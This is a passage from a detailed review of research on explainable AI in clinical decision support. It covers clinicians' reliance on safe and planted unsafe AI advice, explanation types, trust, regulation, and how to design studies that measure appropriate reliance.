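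The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, but also 29% of the safe ones. (The paper's summary gives 92% for unsafe advice, but that figure includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion, and the 29% for safe advice does not.) They could clearly tell safe from unsafe advice, although the unsafe doses were deliberately extreme and they might have missed a subtler error.

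None of this shows that explanations helped, because the physicians saw four of them with every recommendation, so there was no comparison without them. In the eye-tracking analysis by Nagendran and colleagues, the 19 physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. For a single explanation, the average rose only from 75 to 94, and the sample was too small to distinguish that increase from chance.

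A more basic problem is that, for a given patient, the explanations were identical whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe. A physician who read them closely could at most have noticed that they didn't fit the recommended dose. The finding that explanations failed to "rescue" these physicians is therefore weak evidence about explanations in general.

### Do some clinicians benefit more than others?

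Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, showed how much individual clinicians differ. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. They normally take measurements, so none had trained to do this by eye. They went through 65 images at each of three stages, at least a day apart. They worked alone at the first stage, saw an AI model's estimate at the second, and also saw an explanation at the third. The explanation matched parts of the image to similar-looking parts of training images.

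The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and then to 14.3 when the explanation was added. The further reduction of 1.4 days was not statistically significant (p = 0.6).

That test treats the stages as if different people had taken part in each. The paper also lists how much each person's error changed between the second and third stages, which allows a more sensitive calculation. The average improvement is still 1.4 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. Ten people are too few to distinguish a worthwhile benefit from a small harm. The explanation always came last, so practice may have increased the measured improvement, and tiredness or boredom may have reduced it.

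Six participants did better with explanations and four did worse, with changes in average error ranging from a 7.1-day decrease to a 4.6-day increase. Some of this spread must be chance, since anyone's average error would vary a little between rounds. But two cases suggest how explanations can have opposite effects on different people. One participant said that seeing where the model was looking improved their trust and understanding. Their agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% of images, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped revealing its predictions. Their agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days.

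The model's average error was 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by copying its estimates. In this task, an explanation could help just by making people use the model more, whether or not they understood it. To check whether reliance was appropriate, Nicolson and colleagues compared the model's error on each image with the error in the participant's first estimate.

Appropriate reliance was 65.8% with predictions alone and 69.2% with explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. With explanations, participants under-relied more than twice as often as they over-relied. The measure is easy to apply when no sharp line separates right estimates from wrong ones, but it counts even a change of one day toward the model's prediction as reliance.

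Weight of advice rose slightly, from 0.65 to 0.71, but this could be chance. Confidence rose from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, a statistically significant but tiny change that may only reflect doing the task for the third time. Trust did not rise. Agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but this change was not statistically significant.

Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age, experience or attitude to AI, predicted who would benefit. But participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to be the ones who had improved. In the 2023 prescribing study, how useful the intensive care doctors found the explanations was not linked to how closely they followed the advice. The first result is about accuracy and is based on ten people, while the second is about adherence.

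Task expertise is a more promising predictor. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice that was always correct. Marking the finding on the image raised accuracy by 5.7 points among physicians in internal and emergency medicine and by 3.4 points among radiologists, but only the first gain was statistically significant. The published analysis doesn't test whether the two gains differ, so it doesn't establish that non-experts benefit more. On the hardest case, the marks seemed to help radiologists a good deal as well.

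The advice in the X-ray experiment was never wrong, so the experiment can't show whether the same marks would have misled non-experts. The Milan experiment suggests that they wouldn't necessarily. Without heatmaps, its least experienced readers followed wrong advice more often than the other readers did (in 41.7% of cases when the advice came first). They also improved most with heatmaps (to 20.0%), but there were only two readers at each level of experience. *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (HospiMedica, August 2026) reported on research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which the benefits and risks of explanations for skin disease varied with the user's expertise.

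Knowing about AI may not protect clinicians from making poor decisions with it. In an experiment on choosing antidepressants, clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning picked the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. The familiar group was more confident and rated the recommendations as more useful, but tended to choose worse drugs.

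### Does the type of explanation matter?

That antidepressant experiment is also the most careful comparison of explanation types. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) recruited 220 US clinicians in August 2019, nearly 90% of them psychiatrists. Each made 17 decisions about invented patients with depression: five without advice, eight with a good recommendation at the top of a list, and four with a bad one. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real model. Five experts had scored each drug for each patient as 1 (best choice), 0.5 (fair) or 0 (worst).

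Without advice, clinicians scored 0.357 on average. The table shows their scores with each type of explanation.

| Explanation | What it contained | Good recommendation | Bad recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing beyond the recommendations | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | A statement that the advice used the patient's diagnosis codes | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features | Four facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
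| Prescribing rules | Experts' rules of thumb, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Good recommendations had no significant effect overall, while bad ones significantly lowered scores. Jacobs and colleagues emphasise that bad recommendations explained with a list of features did significantly worse than no advice at all. But most of that drop came from the recommendation, since bad advice with no explanation lowered the score by 0.059 and the list of features lowered it by another 0.036. The confidence intervals for those two conditions overlap widely, so the experiment doesn't establish that the features did harm.

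When the advice was bad, clinicians did best on average with the prescribing rules and worst with the patient features. This may be because a rule gives them something to check the drug against, whereas four true facts about the patient can make any recommendation look well considered. But the differences are small enough to be chance, and even the placebo did about as well as the other explanations.

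Since then, language models have made longer explanations easy to produce. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reported on 101 US radiologists who each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, a much weaker model than those available when the paper appeared. The output was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

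Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Neither the plain diagnosis nor the list clearly improved accuracy compared with no AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning steps help physicians find and correct the model's errors.

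But the advice changed along with the explanation. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when it reasoned step by step, 15 when it gave a plain diagnosis, and 13 when it ranked five possibilities, counting only the first. One more correct diagnosis in 20 would add 5 points for radiologists who always followed the model, so better advice could account for much of the 7.2-point advantage. The step-by-step answers were also three times as long as the plain ones. After the researchers adjusted for radiologists' experience and background, the advantage over the plain diagnosis was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.081).

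*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a report on the same experiment, found that the list of five diagnoses created a higher risk of following incorrect advice, even though it resembles how physicians normally reason and so should suit the task. This may be because justifying each of the five diagnoses makes the wrong ones look well supported too.

### Which criteria did the explanations meet?

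None of these researchers scored their explanations against the three criteria, so the entries below are judgments based on how the explanations worked and what participants said about them.

| Explanation | Fit to the task | Actionability | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-based, Jabbour and colleagues | Partial: on an X-ray that clinicians already had | Could prompt a second look | Not tested |
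| Patient features, Jacobs and colleagues | Partial: repeats facts in the case | Weak: no link from the facts to a drug | No model to test |
| Prescribing rules, Jacobs and colleagues | Good: written by experts in the field | Strong: links symptoms to drugs | No model to test |
| Important features, Nagendran and colleagues (2023) | Doubtful: some looked implausible | Weak: doesn't justify a dose | Not tested |
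| Four types together, Festor and colleagues | Mixed: a lot to read at a bedside | Some: included the predicted effect of a dose on mortality | Failed |
| Marks on X-rays, Gaube and colleagues (2023) | Good | Shows where to look | Not tested |
| Marks on brain scans, Gaube and colleagues (2024) | Good | Shows where to look | Not tested |
| Similar image parts, Nicolson and colleagues | Poor for several participants | Weak | Partly built in |
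| Reasoning steps, Spitzer and colleagues | Good | Gives steps to check | Not tested |
| Heatmaps, AuntMinnieEurope | Good | Shows where to look | Doubtful where researchers altered the advice |

The ultrasound model is unusual because it calculates its estimate from the same similarities it displays. On average, the four comparisons on screen covered 80% of its reasoning, so the explanation should change when the estimate does. Participants still found the explanation confusing. One complained that the matched images sometimes showed a different part of the skull, and another said they came from pregnancies at completely different stages.

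No experiment deliberately varied one criterion while keeping the others fixed. Jacobs and colleagues came closest. Their prescribing rules were more actionable than their list of features and accompanied the same recommendations, but also differed in content and wording. Spitzer and colleagues deliberately varied the format, but the quality of the advice varied with it. None of the experiments was designed to vary consistency. Festor and colleagues violated consistency by showing the same explanations with safe and unsafe doses, but they had no comparison group whose explanations changed with the advice.

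Across the experiments, explanations did best when clinicians could check them against the scan or the case description. A clinician can look for a bleed where a scan is marked, and may notice that a reasoning step contradicts the case description. Lists of important features did worst, in both the antidepressant and the prescribing experiments. The respiratory failure study is a partial exception because its image-based explanations had no clear effect. Heart failure and chronic lung disease often affect large areas of both lungs, so a highlighted region may give a reader less to check than a mark on a single bleed would.

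If that pattern holds, the bar chart at triage is one of the less promising designs. The nurse can retake the man's pulse and confirm it is 112, but she can't tell from the chart whether a pulse of 112 should add 30 points to his risk.

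## Is clinicians' trust the right goal for an explanation?

Developers often add explanations to earn clinicians' trust. The argument is that explanations produce trust, that clinicians will not use a tool they don't trust, and that using the tool improves care. If all three claims are true, explanations improve care, and a rise in trust is good evidence that an explanation works.

### Do clinicians have to trust a tool to use it?

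Trust and use do tend to go together. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found that clinicians' attitudes toward AI, including trust, consistently predicted whether they accepted its recommendations. But willingness on a questionnaire is easier to find than a change in behaviour. Of the 57 studies in another 2026 review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 28 reported more trust, confidence or willingness to use a system, and 11 observed a positive change in what clinicians did. (Some of the others may not have looked for one.)

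Hospitals also use AI tools that work without explanations. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) gives two examples. LumineticsCore screens for diabetic eye disease at more than 1,000 US sites, and the Epic Sepsis Model has stayed in use despite alert fatigue and poor results in outside tests. Neither example shows that clinicians trust the tools' output. LumineticsCore works autonomously, so no clinician has to be convinced by its reading of each image, and a nurse may respond to a sepsis alert because hospital rules require it.

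Trust may not be enough either. In *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 US physicians about a mock-up of a tool that recommends drugs and doses. Physicians said they would avoid its outputs if their legal liability was unclear. In a malpractice case, the court considers whether the physician met professional standards of skill and diligence, based on evidence that includes medical records and specialty guidelines. A chart of the inputs behind a recommendation doesn't show how a court would view a physician's decision to follow it.

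### Do explanations produce trust?

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, screened 778 articles published up to March 2023 and found ten that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust in AI. Five reported that explanations raised trust, three found no effect, and two found that explanations could raise or lower it, depending on factors such as their complexity. The review's discussion lists one of the three null results as inconclusive, probably the one from a study with only two physicians.

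The five positive results are weaker evidence than their number would suggest. One study surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan about their trust in AI with and without explanations. In another, 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust, and about 10% disagreed. A third didn't clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust. Asking people whether an explanation raised their trust tends to encourage them to say yes. Brown and colleagues asked nurses and physicians a similar question and got mild agreement for every type of explanation, from 0.30 for rules to 0.54 for feature attributions, on a scale where 0 is neutral and 2 is the maximum.

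Some of the studies that found no effect are also weak. One used radiologists' confidence in their own classifications of knee images as a stand-in for trust in AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate or higher in all ten studies.

Newer evidence is more favourable, at least for medical images. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, covers 33 assessments of trust or confidence. Explanations raised trust or confidence in 24 assessments, had mixed effects in seven and had no significant effect in one. In the remaining assessment, trust was lower because the explanation highlighted the wrong places.

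Explanations often raise the trust that clinicians report, especially when the explanations are short and clinically relevant. But one of the mixed studies in the 2024 review shows why raising trust is not enough. In that study, 41 physicians and pharmacists making decisions about chemotherapy accepted the AI's recommendations more readily when they came with explanations. The explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations.

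### Does more use mean better care?

Suppose a triage nurse and the model disagree about 100 patients, and exactly one of them is right each time. She follows the model in half of these cases. Adding an explanation raises that to 70% but doesn't help her tell good advice from bad. If the model is right in 70 of the disagreements, her correct decisions rise from 50 to 58. If it is right in only 40, they fall from 50 to 46. Her trust could rise by the same amount in both cases, even though her decisions improve in only one.

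So whether the last premise is true depends on the tool, and hospitals often have little evidence about the tool. Hekler and Buettner cite an analysis of 521 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), only 22 of which had been tested in a randomised trial. The experiments with deliberately wrong advice showed how much accuracy clinicians can lose by following a bad model.

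More trust from clinicians is good for patients only if the tools and predictions they trust are trustworthy. Several studies suggest that trust ratings don't reflect whether they are.

Explanations often raise clinicians' reported trust in a tool. Almost any vendor can add an explanatory chart to a display, but making a model more accurate is hard, so a hospital that picked the tool with the highest trust ratings could easily end up with a less accurate one.

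Health professionals may trust an AI system for reasons other than its explanations. In *Towards HCXAI*, by Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, 41 health professionals ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in their trust. In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (2026), 68 clinicians rated a triage scenario as less explainable than two others (3.92 against 4.47 and 4.54) but no less trustworthy, though the study could only have detected fairly large differences.

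Clinicians can also trust a model's low-confidence predictions as much as its high-confidence ones. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), explanations raised clinicians' trust in the AI's decisions by 17.5% compared with the AI's diagnosis alone. The display also showed how confident the model was, but trust averaged 6.95 for high-confidence predictions and 6.96 for low-confidence ones. Trust did vary with agreement, averaging 7.55 when clinicians agreed with the diagnosis and 4.8 when they didn't. These ratings may mostly have reflected whether the AI shared the clinician's opinion.

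An explanation can lower clinicians' trust and still be useful. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) compared several displays with the Centor score, a standard points score for strep throat. Trust ratings were 0.24 points lower when clinicians saw how much each feature contributed, and 0.41 points lower when they saw how well the system performed. The main result was still better accuracy. A developer trying to maximise trust would have removed the performance figures, which are among the things a careful clinician most needs.

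In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, experienced clinicians tend to trust AI less than junior ones, who have more to gain from it, so trust is roughly where it should be across the workforce. But clinicians often trust individual recommendations too much or too little, because they frequently can't tell which ones are correct. None of the ten studies in the 2024 review tried to determine how much trust was appropriate.

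### Could validation carry the burden instead?

If trust is the wrong goal, one response is to ask for better testing instead of explanations. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable. They found no consensus and no movement toward one.

Opponents of requiring explanations point out that doctors already use treatments without fully knowing how they work, including paracetamol, metformin, many antidepressants and gastric bypass surgery. Trials show that these treatments help, and that is considered enough. Theories about how treatments work have often turned out to be wrong. London, the most prominent writer on this side, adds that choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand can harm or kill patients. Some clinicians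 are comfortable without an explanation. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a 2026 review, quotes a resident physician who said, "I don't really need to know how the algorithm works".

Part of London's argument assumes that explainable models are less accurate. Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that they don't have to be, and that many opaque models score well by fitting the quirks of benchmark data. Where a readable model does equally well, choosing it sacrifices no accuracy. A points score or a short set of rules may sometimes be enough for triage.

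A stronger objection is that doctors can often expect a drug that worked in a trial to work elsewhere, but a model may do much worse in another hospital, even one nearby. Blackman and Veerapen quote the case of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that had beaten expert ophthalmologists during development. In a hospital in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because the lighting was poor.

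Blackman and Veerapen reply that this is a complaint about testing, and that a clinician can compare a patient with the training data just as they would compare a patient with the people in a drug trial. That works for known differences. If the triage model's training data included few patients over 70, the nurse can discount its score for a man of 71. But a table of ages and diagnoses wouldn't reveal that the model had learned to treat registration desk 2 as a sign of severe illness. Testing the model in the department where it will be used might reveal that, if someone thought to compare its errors by desk.

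Even if local testing shows that the model is right for 90% of patients in this department, the nurse can't tell from that figure whether the man at triage is one of the other 10%. Drug trials also report averages, but a doctor who prescribes metformin can measure the patient's blood sugar over the next few months and change the treatment, whereas the nurse has to place the man in the queue now.

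The other main reply concerns accountability. The Toronto clinicians saw explanations largely as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, a 2026 philosophy paper, argues that opaque models conflict with physicians' professional responsibility and with evidence-based medicine, in which they are expected to appraise the evidence they act on. The public and the professions seem to agree. In a 2026 Romanian survey, *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, 87.8% of respondents said they would not trust an AI recommendation whose reasoning they couldn't verify.

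This reply is weaker than it looks, because a clinician has to justify the decision, and the model's output is only one reason for it. Blackman and Veerapen complain that many arguments for explainability assume that using AI means using nothing else. If the nurse moves the man up the queue, she can point to his age, his vague symptoms and a resting pulse of 112, which she has checked by hand, and add that a locally tested model also rated him high risk. A colleague could reasonably accept that without knowing how the model works, though not if the score were her only reason.

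Toronto researchers reached a similar conclusion from interviews about what makes a decision with AI a good one. They presented 16 participants, nearly all intensive care clinicians, with the case of a four-month-old baby on a ventilator. A simulated model gave a 60% chance that the baby would manage without the ventilator. Participants weighed medical knowledge, the bedside examination, the parents' goals and the model's record, and most wanted to know how the model had performed on patients in their own unit. Under the resulting framework, a decision is good if it was reasonable given all of this, even if the model isn't explainable. The interviewers had planted contradictory information in two of the seven displays. Many participants assumed their own judgment was wrong when an explanation conflicted with it, while others rejected the explanation.

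Patients' preferences are less clear. Hekler and Buettner cite surveys in dermatology in which patients gave explainability more weight than accuracy (26.6% against 20.6%). But when citizens' juries in the UK had to choose between a more accurate and a more explainable healthcare system, 86–92% chose accuracy. Explanations can also mislead patients. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026) describes an experiment in which fluent explanations made laypeople more likely to trust an AI's skin diagnosis, whether or not it was right. The effect was much smaller in people with clinical training.

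### How much can current explanations deliver?

An explanation can help with a single wrong prediction only if it reveals something the score doesn't, which a faithful one sometimes does. If the chart shows desk 2 first, the nurse has good reason to ignore the score. But if the man's pulse is fast because he has just run from the car park, the chart will show heart rate first and look sensible, because the model has the right input and is using it in the usual way. Someone would have to ask him, or retake his pulse after ten minutes, to find the error.

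This fits the experiments on right and wrong advice, where marks that readers could check against a scan did better than lists of influential features.

Explanations are even less useful for justifying a decision. "The model added 30 points for heart rate" describes the model's calculation, but another doctor will want to know what could be causing the fast pulse. The chart might help the nurse document which data the model used, but copying its factors into the notes as her own clinical reasons would misrepresent the model's calculation as medical judgment.

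Clinicians could base some of their trust on information other than explanations. For *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic about a model that suggests which treatment programme suits a patient. The display showed the full spread of uncertainty around each probability, along with the answers that counted for and against it. The psychologists liked both features, but would rely on the model only for low-risk work such as screening before an interview, and only with safeguards such as a flag for suicide risk. They also wanted evaluation data to continue after launch. Limited trust like this, held by people who can name what would change it, seems healthier than a high trust rating.

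### What does the law require?

US law gives developers an incentive to make their software's advice reviewable but doesn't require it. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision support software isn't legally a medical device, and so avoids FDA review. To qualify, it must let health professionals "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images or signals can't qualify.

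A developer who can't meet that condition can still sell the product as a regulated device. According to Hekler and Buettner, about 96.7% of AI devices reach the US market through a route that depends mainly on similarity to an existing device. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA calls transparency and explainability "important factors" but doesn't make them mandatory.

The FDA's guidance on decision support, revised in January 2026, treats software for time-critical decisions as a device because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. A cardiac arrest alarm would therefore need regulatory review even if its explanation were good. This makes sense, since somebody should check the software and the person at the bedside can't. But Hekler and Buettner list the Epic Sepsis Model as exempt from review, although it shows a risk score without an explanation,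 which is hard to reconcile with the wording of the 2016 law.

The European Union's AI Act classifies most medical AI, including triage software, as "high-risk". Article 13 requires instructions that state a system's accuracy, known risks, performance for particular patient groups and input data. The instructions must also describe any ability to provide information that helps to explain outputs, but only "where applicable", so a system that provides no explanations isn't automatically illegal. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to interpret its output correctly, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. The Act has no separate rule for urgent decisions. It requires oversight to suit the risks and the context of use, but how that applies to a nurse with three minutes per patient is largely open to interpretation.

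For AI in medical devices that need outside certification, these duties apply no earlier than August 2027. In late 2026, such products still fall under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which requires instructions to cover intended purpose, performance and remaining risks but doesn't require a reason for each prediction.

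## What should a study with clinicians measure?

Most studies measure what clinicians think of an explanation. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) covers 31 evaluations with clinicians. Sixteen used questionnaires, five had clinicians think aloud as they worked, four used interviews, and the rest used a focus group or a mixture of methods. The median study had about 16 participants, and only nine studies had 30 or more. Clinicians' views were positive in 20 studies, neutral in 11 and negative in none.

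Those attitudes can hide poor results, and even harm. In one of the "neutral" studies, from neurology, clinicians who found the explanations clearer tended to perform worse. In another, from cardiology, explanations raised confidence but didn't change decisions.

Abbas, Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reviewed 62 studies and found a shortage of research on faithfulness, clinicians' trust and usability in real settings. Their ten-point quality checklist gives one point for testing faithfulness and one for involving clinicians or other users. Studies needed five points to enter the review, so a study that did neither could still qualify.

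### A measure for each criterion

Researchers can measure task fit by timing how long a nurse takes to find the key fact and checking that she has understood it. Clinicians outside the study should decide beforehand what that fact is for each case, such as "the model reacted mainly to the patient's pulse". The most useful result is the share of nurses who answer correctly within the time they would have in practice. Fast wrong answers improve the average answering time, and averaging only the correct answers leaves out nurses who never found the fact. At least one question should test a likely misreading, such as whether slowing the patient's pulse would lower his risk by 30 points.

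A study should measure whether explanations help clinicians understand a model's errors, as well as whether clinicians find them easy to read. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, tested CORONET, a tool that helps decide whether to admit people who have both cancer and COVID-19. Of 23 health professionals, 18 found its SHAP chart easy to interpret. But only six said the explanations improved their understanding of when and why the model was wrong, and four said their understanding got worse.

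For actionability, researchers should record the nurse's next action and judge whether it suited the patient. She could write in her own answer or choose from a list, such as retaking the pulse, ordering an electrocardiogram or moving the patient up the queue. Emergency clinicians who don't know which display she saw would then rate her choice. Counting changed actions without rating them would favour a chart that led nurses to order an electrocardiogram for everyone.

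Once a tool is in use, researchers can also measure what happens to patients. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) summarises an evaluation of a triage tool, which found that nurses identified patients who needed critical care more accurately and that patients moved through the department faster. These outcomes matter more than a rating, but they reflect the effect of the whole tool. To isolate the explanation's effect, some nurses would have to use the tool's score without the explanation.

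To test consistency, researchers can change the explanation and see whether decisions change. Suppose two equally accurate models, trained with different random seeds, both give the man a score of 70% but produce different charts. Researchers show each chart to 100 randomly chosen nurses, and 45 move him up the queue with one chart and 60 with the other. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 29. His place in the queue then depends partly on a random number used in training.

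The study also needs a version in which his pulse is 85 and the score and chart change accordingly. If decisions stay the same in that version too, the nurses may not be reading the chart.

### Why accuracy alone can reward deference

Suppose an AI gives advice on 100 cases and is right in 80. Without explanations, clinicians follow correct advice 70% of the time and wrong advice 60% of the time. With explanations, they follow correct advice 90% of the time and wrong advice 85% of the time. For simplicity, assume that clinicians who reject wrong advice always find the correct answer, and that those who reject correct advice always answer incorrectly.

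| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed, out of 80 | 56 | 72 |
| Wrong advice followed, out of 20 | 12 | 17 |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 20 | 8 | 3 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 56 + 8 = 64 | 72 + 3 = 75 |

A study that reported only accuracy would show a gain of 11 correct decisions. But clinicians would get 80 decisions right by accepting every recommendation, and the explanations have mostly moved them towards doing that. They now follow 17 of the 20 wrong recommendations, up from 12.

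Signal detection theory separates how well people tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they say yes. It converts each rate into a position on the bell curve, written z, and subtracts:

without explanations: z(0.70) − z(0.60) = 0.27

with explanations: z(0.90) − z(0.85) = 0.25

By this measure, clinicians are no better at telling right advice from wrong. They are just more willing to follow it.

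Whether the extra willingness to follow advice helps depends on how often the model is right and how much harm each kind of error does. With these explanations, clinicians follow right advice 20 percentage points more often and wrong advice 25 points more often, so accuracy rises whenever the model is right more than 25 / (20 + 25) = 56% of the time. Clinicians reject 8 good recommendations instead of 24, but accept 5 more bad ones. If accepting a bad recommendation does more than 16 / 5 = 3.2 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the explanations do more harm than good even though they improve accuracy.

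Studies should therefore separately report the two rates at which clinicians follow the AI's advice, along with the accuracy of the AI alone and of clinicians alone. Weight of advice, which would also rise in this example, is not a substitute for these measures.

### What to compare the explanation with

A study with clinicians needs a comparison group that sees the prediction without an explanation. A pilot linked to the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, had no such group. The regulator held workshops where clinicians, data scientists and its own staff examined explanations for models of heart attack risk. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports on these workshops and on the pilot, which involved eight other clinicians.

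Each clinician in the pilot read ten synthetic patient records, diagnosed each patient and listed their main reasons. They then saw the AI's diagnosis, its confidence and a LIME explanation. The clinicians' overall view differed from the AI's on six patients, and they switched to the AI's answer on five of them. This improved accuracy overall, but one of the five was a high-risk patient whom the AI had called low risk. The regulators saw that case as a sign of overreliance.

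Alattal and colleagues report that trust and diagnostic accuracy increased with the explanations. However, the clinicians might have changed their minds just as often after seeing only the AI's diagnosis and confidence. The AI was also right about four of the six disputed patients, so deferring to it would have improved accuracy too.

The regulators also questioned the answer key. Some patients recorded as low risk might have had a heart attack after the records ended, so a clinician who called them high risk could have been marked wrong for a correct answer. Researchers should decide how to settle such cases before they see anyone's answers.

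A sham explanation controls for the effect of having something to read. In the triage study, it could be a panel of the same size and style as the real chart that shows the same sentence for every patient: "This score uses age, vital signs and the main complaint." The sentence is true but doesn't explain any particular patient's score. If nurses do equally well with the sham and the real chart, the chart's content isn't helping them. The antidepressant experiment included such a placebo, which did about as well as the real explanations.

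### Planting wrong advice

A study needs to include cases where the AI's advice is wrong, because if the advice is always right, researchers can't tell clinicians who simply defer to it from those who use good judgment. The best source of wrong advice is the model's own mistakes, shown with the explanations it produced for them. Altering only the recommendation, as in the Milan mammography experiment, can create errors that are easier to spot than the model's real ones.

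Wrong advice should also vary in how easy it is to detect. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, gave members of the public 40 predictions about other people's income, eight of them wrong. The display gave a warning, such as low confidence, for four of the wrong predictions and was misleadingly reassuring for the other four. A triage study could include errors that a faithful chart reveals, such as relying on registration desk 2, and errors that it can't reveal, such as misreading a fast pulse caused by running from the car park.

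If the model is right 95% of the time, a realistic set of 40 cases contains only two errors. Including more errors gives better data on whether participants reject wrong advice, but may make them unusually suspicious. One option is to include more errors than the real tool makes, then use the two rates below to calculate the result at the tool's real accuracy. This assumes the extra errors haven't changed how participants behave. Researchers should tell participants beforehand that some advice may be wrong, and explain the errors afterwards. They should plant errors only in simulations, never in the care of real patients.

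### First judgments and the order of cases

Recording a clinician's judgment before she sees the AI's advice shows whether she followed the AI or already agreed with it. Without that record, a nurse who ranks a patient as high risk counts as relying on the model even if she would have ranked him that way without it. But committing to an answer first may make her think harder or defend her initial view. Researchers can check for this by asking only half the nurses for a first judgment.

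A study shouldn't always show participants the cases with explanations last. In the CORONET study, everyone saw five cases with the model's score alone, then five different cases with the score, a plot of earlier patients and a SHAP chart. Each set included one patient whom the model wrongly recommended sending home because it didn't account for cancer emergencies. Of the 23 professionals, 15 followed the wrong advice without an explanation and 11 followed it with one. The explanation might have helped, but the difference could also be due to the different patients or the practice participants got from the first set.

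The same problem affects the study's evidence of harm. When participants agreed with the model, their median decision time was 48 seconds without explanations and 38 with them. When they disagreed, it was 61 seconds without explanations and 84 with them, though that difference could be chance. Wysocki and colleagues suggest that explanations made people too comfortable when the model confirmed their view. That may be true, but practice would also speed up easy decisions. To separate the two effects, half the participants should start with explanations, and each patient should appear with an explanation for only some participants.

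Swapping the order of the displays doesn't remove every carry-over effect. A nurse who has learned from the charts that the model relies heavily on pulse will remember that when working without them. If that seems likely to matter, researchers should give different nurses different displays, which requires more nurses.

### Time pressure and interruptions

A triage nurse has only a few minutes for each patient, and reading the chart takes up some of that time. A study should therefore set one time limit for the whole decision, including time to read the explanation. Otherwise a long explanation may look helpful only because the study gave people extra time to read it.

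Researchers should also plan interruptions. In every condition, a colleague could ask a question 15 seconds after the chart appears. The researchers would record whether the nurse goes back to the chart and whether she remembers it correctly. Unplanned interruptions are harder to use. In the CORONET study, which participants completed online without supervision, Wysocki and colleagues suspected that interruptions had caused some odd timings. Nine of the 23 participants also spent less than six minutes on all ten patients, so some of them may not have read the explanations properly.

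Small time savings may not matter. In *AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings*, AI support reduced decision time by 12%, but this was only ten seconds, which the researchers doubted was clinically important. A small study can also miss a real delay. The ten participants in the ultrasound study by Nicolson and colleagues took 17.2 seconds per image with predictions and 19.6 with explanations. The paper's heading for this result is "Explanations did not slow participants", but the times varied so much between people that the data are also compatible with a delay of more than ten seconds.

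### How much information do the judgments contain?

If ten clinicians each judge 20 cases, the study has 200 judgments, but they don't give as much information as 200 independent ones. A cautious clinician will tend to be cautious in all 20 cases. The intraclass correlation measures how alike one person's judgments are, from 0 for no more alike than anyone else's to 1 for identical. Statisticians use it to calculate an effective sample size:

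effective sample size = total judgments / (1 + (judgments per clinician − 1) × intraclass correlation)

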